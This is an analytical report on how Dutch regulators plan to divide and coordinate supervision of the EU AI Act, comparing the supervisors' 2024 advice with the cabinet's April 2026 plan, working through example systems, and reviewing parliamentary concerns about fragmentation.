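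## How supervisors divide the work and cooperate

Before the EU formally adopted the AI Act, Van Dijk argued for closer cooperation between supervisors. In the signed opening of the RDI's annual plan for 2024 (*Jaarplan 2024*), she wrote that the traditional approach of each supervisor watching its own sector is no longer enough. Technologies such as AI are complex, spread quickly and affect the whole economy at once.

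Her answer was "network cooperation" between existing supervisors. They would pool their efforts, fill gaps in each other's expertise and limit the burden on the organisations they inspect. Her proposal is milder than her criticism of the sectoral approach suggests, because it would keep all the sectoral supervisors.

Van Dijk again argued for cooperation in her foreword to the RDI's plan for 2025–2029, but without the criticism. She named two existing forums for it, the Inspectieraad (a council of national inspectorates) and the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (a platform for digital supervisors). In an unsigned chapter of the same plan, the RDI offers to draw up general supervisory frameworks with its fellow supervisors and to take the lead, while respecting each supervisor's independence.

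She applied the argument to AI in June 2024, when the AP and the RDI publicly presented their advice on the Dutch system. The RDI's accompanying statement, *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*, quotes her as saying that "cooperation is key" to concentrating knowledge and coordinating the work. In the Dutch version in Computable, she adds that companies need to cooperate with each other too. The RDI's short statement on the final advice of November 2024 also puts cooperation first but does not quote her.

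### Why one supervisor is not enough

AP chair Aleid Wolfsen's practical reason, given in the June statement, was that companies developing high-risk AI often sell it in more than one sector, so an authority that sees only one sector misses what those companies do in the others. He also thought it efficient to bring specialist knowledge together in one place.

But specialists in AI may not know the setting in which people use it. An education inspector knows what a wrong grade can do to a pupil's school career, and a health inspector knows how doctors work under time pressure. The supervisors wrote in their first advice, in November 2023, that they have to judge an AI system in the context of its use.

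Together, these points are a good argument for cooperation, but they don't establish who should have the final say, which matters most when two supervisors disagree.

### The advice of 2024

In 2023 the supervisors still saw two ways to cover high-risk uses of AI, such as in education and recruitment, that fell outside existing product supervision. The government could assign each use to the inspectorate for the most closely related sector, or assign many of them to one broad authority that would draw on the inspectorates' knowledge. The supervisors compared the two options for each use in workshops and preferred the broad authority in most cases.

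In their advice of May 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the RDI explain the drawbacks of having each sectoral inspectorate do its own market surveillance. A sectoral inspectorate mainly deals with the schools or employers that use a system. Market surveillance also covers the system's maker, importer and distributor, who may have no other link with the sector. An inspectorate would therefore need new powers, such as having a system taken off the market, and broad knowledge of fundamental rights. It would be expensive for every inspectorate to build this up separately.

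The supervisors therefore proposed that the AP supervise most of these uses, with two main exceptions. The financial supervisors AFM and DNB (the Dutch central bank) would deal with financial services. The RDI and the transport inspectorate ILT would share critical infrastructure, with the RDI mostly responsible for digital infrastructure and energy, and the ILT for road traffic and water.

The final advice of November 2024 also covered products that already fall under European rules. Their existing supervisors would continue to oversee them, and the RDI would coordinate this work. The AP would also supervise compliance with the transparency duties, because many chatbots and image generators either fall outside the high-risk categories or serve several sectors.

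Even within product supervision, the boundaries are not always clear. The advice gives the example of a professional machine, which the Labour Inspectorate supervises. If the machine's AI fails and makes food unsafe, the food and product safety authority NVWA is also involved, and the supervisors could not yet say which of the two would be responsible.

The AP and the RDI led the drafting of the advice and both received large roles, so their own interests may have influenced it. However, they prepared it with 20 other supervisors, and the Inspectieraad and the platform for digital supervisors approved it. The reasons for not dividing the Act among all the inspectorates are also convincing in themselves.

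### What the cabinet adopted

The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat wrote in April 2026 that the cabinet had largely adopted the advice. The table below confirms this, as the only change concerns the courts.

| Area | Advice of 2024 | Cabinet's plan of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products already under EU rules | NVWA, Labour Inspectorate, ILT, RDI, health inspectorate IGJ | The same five |
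| Critical infrastructure | RDI and ILT | RDI and ILT |
| Credit scoring and insurance premiums | AFM and DNB; AP outside financial services | The same |
| Biometrics, education, work, public services, emergency calls, law enforcement, migration, elections | AP | AP |
| Courts | AP, with safeguards for judicial independence | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; president of the Council of State's administrative law division |
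| Banned uses | AP; AFM for manipulation or exploitation by financial institutions | The same |
| Transparency duties | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions | The same |

The cabinet's ten market surveillance authorities are the AP, the RDI, the ILT, the NVWA, the Labour Inspectorate, the IGJ, the AFM, DNB and the two judicial authorities. *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives the number as eight but lists all ten. There are eight without the two judicial authorities, and the 2024 advice also proposed eight bodies.

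Removing the courts from the AP's supervision makes sense, because an outside agency that inspects judges' software could come close to interfering with how they decide cases. But it means two more bodies have to learn market surveillance for a small number of systems.

The cabinet also decided that the AP would supervise compliance with the AI Act independently of its privacy supervision, and that decisions under the Act would need the consent of the board member responsible for AI. This should prevent AI supervision from becoming a branch of privacy law.

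In its letter, the cabinet does not mention the power the supervisors wanted the RDI to have over AI products that don't fit within any single authority's field. Members of PRO asked the cabinet where it departs from the advice and whether the supervisors can accept the result.

### Four systems and their supervisors

A talking doll that runs on AI can involve three authorities. The NVWA would continue to inspect toys, although the high-risk requirements apply only if European toy rules already require an outside body to assess the doll. The AP would check whether the maker is open about the fact that the child is talking to a machine. If the doll connects to wifi, it also contains radio equipment, which the RDI inspects. The coordinators should make sure that the three authorities do not all ask the maker for the same documents.

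Software that helps doctors read scans is a simpler case, because the IGJ already supervises medical devices. The IGJ would decide whether the software meets the requirements and could ask the RDI for help with a difficult technical question about the AI.

Which authority supervises a credit scoring system depends on who uses it. The AFM and DNB would supervise a bank's use, because financial law already contains some of the same requirements and the supervisors want the same authorities to enforce both sets of rules. If a phone company scores new customers before giving them a contract, the AP would probably be responsible. The coordinators' task is to keep supervision consistent, since the bank and the phone company may have bought the same software.

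The AP supervises a recruitment tool that ranks job applicants, whatever sector the employer is in. The Labour Inspectorate knows more about workplaces, but under the AI Act it would supervise only products such as lifts and pressure equipment. It could tell the AP about problems it sees at employers. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, the AP could also ask the Commission's AI Office for information about the model or request an investigation.

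Cases are most difficult when intervening against the maker harms the users. In the final advice, the AP and the RDI imagine an AI system that almost all Dutch secondary schools use to assess pupils and that turns out to discriminate. The market surveillance authority could order the maker to repair it and restrict its use in the meantime, which would leave schools without their usual way of assessing pupils. The AP would have to plan the intervention with the Education Inspectorate so that teaching can continue.

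Such planning needs a legal basis. The Education Inspectorate would not be a market surveillance authority, so the European rules on how those authorities share information probably cover it only partly. The supervisors therefore asked for a national law that lets all of them share incident reports, signs of risk and news of ongoing investigations. They also wanted a general cooperation agreement, with additional agreements between pairs of supervisors where necessary.

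### Where supervisors meet

In the Netherlands, supervisors have prepared for the AI Act mainly through the working group on AI supervision, which the RDI chairs. More than 20 supervisors have taken part, including many that will not become market surveillance authorities. They produced the advice through workshops, knowledge sessions and exchanges of notes. The group is useful for agreeing on a system, but too large to manage an urgent investigation.

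The AP and the RDI set up the AI Coordination Centre in 2025 for their joint work as coordinators. According to the RDI, they also made agreements there on steering and on cooperation between supervisors. The RDI's annual report gives no details of the centre's staff or budget, or of the content of these agreements.

The RDI already has some experience with this kind of coordination in cybersecurity, where it leads a group of supervisors who compare their policies and agree on what to do when an organisation falls under more than one supervisor. They want to apply the same standards so that a company does not receive conflicting instructions. This is a useful model for AI, though the AI Act covers a wider range of subjects, from toys to asylum decisions.

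The European working group, also led by the RDI, met six times in 2025. Supervisors use it to compare methods so that similar AI systems receive similar treatment in different countries. The RDI reports participants from "about 40 other member states", which cannot be right, as the EU has 27. The RDI may have counted authorities or included countries outside the EU.

This group is separate from the AI Board, the official body in which member states advise on applying the Act. The Dutch supervisors want a say there too and proposed a national secretariat, run by the AP and the RDI, to prepare the Dutch contribution. Six meetings a year are enough to exchange methods and get to know colleagues, but probably not to settle many individual cases.

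In June 2025 the RDI and UNESCO launched the Global Network of AI Supervisors at a UNESCO forum on the ethics of AI. It exists because many AI products sold in Europe come from elsewhere or depend on suppliers on several continents. The RDI says the network is growing quickly but does not say how many members it has. A contact in the maker's home country could help a Dutch inspector obtain information, but the network gives the inspector no powers abroad.

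### Fragmentation and the single desk

In written questions in 2026, several parties in the Tweede Kamer worried that ten authorities would be too many. The VVD thought the cabinet had explained how it wanted to spread supervision but had not justified doing so. The cabinet does not appear to have published answers yet, so its April letter and the supervisors' advice are the best available replies.

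The cabinet's main argument is that companies can stay with the supervisor they know. The cabinet also tries to limit fragmentation by giving the AP most of the areas that have no obvious supervisor. For products, the AI Act makes the existing supervisors the default. A country needs reasons to depart from this, and the cabinet saw none.

Spreading the work among existing supervisors is better than creating a single AI authority, provided that coordination works. A new authority would have to learn about medical devices, lifts and banking from scratch, and the existing supervisors would still inspect the same products under older laws. A single authority would, however, be easier to explain to the public.

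D66 doubted that ten authorities would interpret the Act in the same way. It asked which instruments the AP and the RDI would get to promote consistency, and suggested joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation or supervision agendas. The aims in the cabinet's letter include a uniform explanation of the rules, the exchange of good practices and joint investigations. The draft Implementation Act goes further because, according to Loyens & Loeff, it requires the authorities to agree on formal cooperation protocols, which must also cover the consistent interpretation of key concepts.

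A protocol helps, but it does not settle every disagreement. The NVWA and the IGJ might disagree, for example, about how much human oversight a system needs. JA21 asked who leads when powers overlap and how the AP and the RDI can enforce coordination. In their 2024 advice, the supervisors say that the cooperation agreement can include a procedure for disagreements. They also insist on their independence, so a coordinator probably could not overrule another supervisor. D66's idea of joint guidelines would help most if the supervisors published them, because companies could then point out when an authority departs from them.

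Differences between countries are also a problem, and D66 asked how the cabinet would keep these differences from confusing companies that work across borders. The European working group partly addresses this, but it too relies on persuasion.

The CDA asked how companies, citizens and institutions would find the right supervisor. The cabinet's answer is the central contact point at the RDI, where anyone can ask questions about supervision of the Act. This gives them a place to start, but the doll's maker would still have to deal with three authorities afterwards, unless they agree that one of them speaks for all. In their final advice, the supervisors promised to deal with the Act's complexity among themselves rather than "export" it to the companies. One test of this promise will be whether a company has to submit the same technical file more than once.

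In November 2026, members of parliament complained about digital coordination more generally. Reijner (2026) reports in *Toenemend gemor in Kamer over gebrekkige digitale regie* that parties from left to right wanted more direction from the cabinet, especially on cyber resilience, and that the cabinet remained mostly vague. A discussion about glasses with an AI camera became the typical example of fragmentation. El Boujdaini and Kathmann's motion for an inventory followed a week later.

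The planned division would work fairly well for such glasses. The RDI would inspect the radio equipment, and the AP would look at the personal data and any biometric identification. The two authorities already work together closely. But AI policy is spread over many ministries, and the AI Coordination Centre cannot coordinate them. The state secretary for economic affairs sent the April letter on behalf of six other members of the government.
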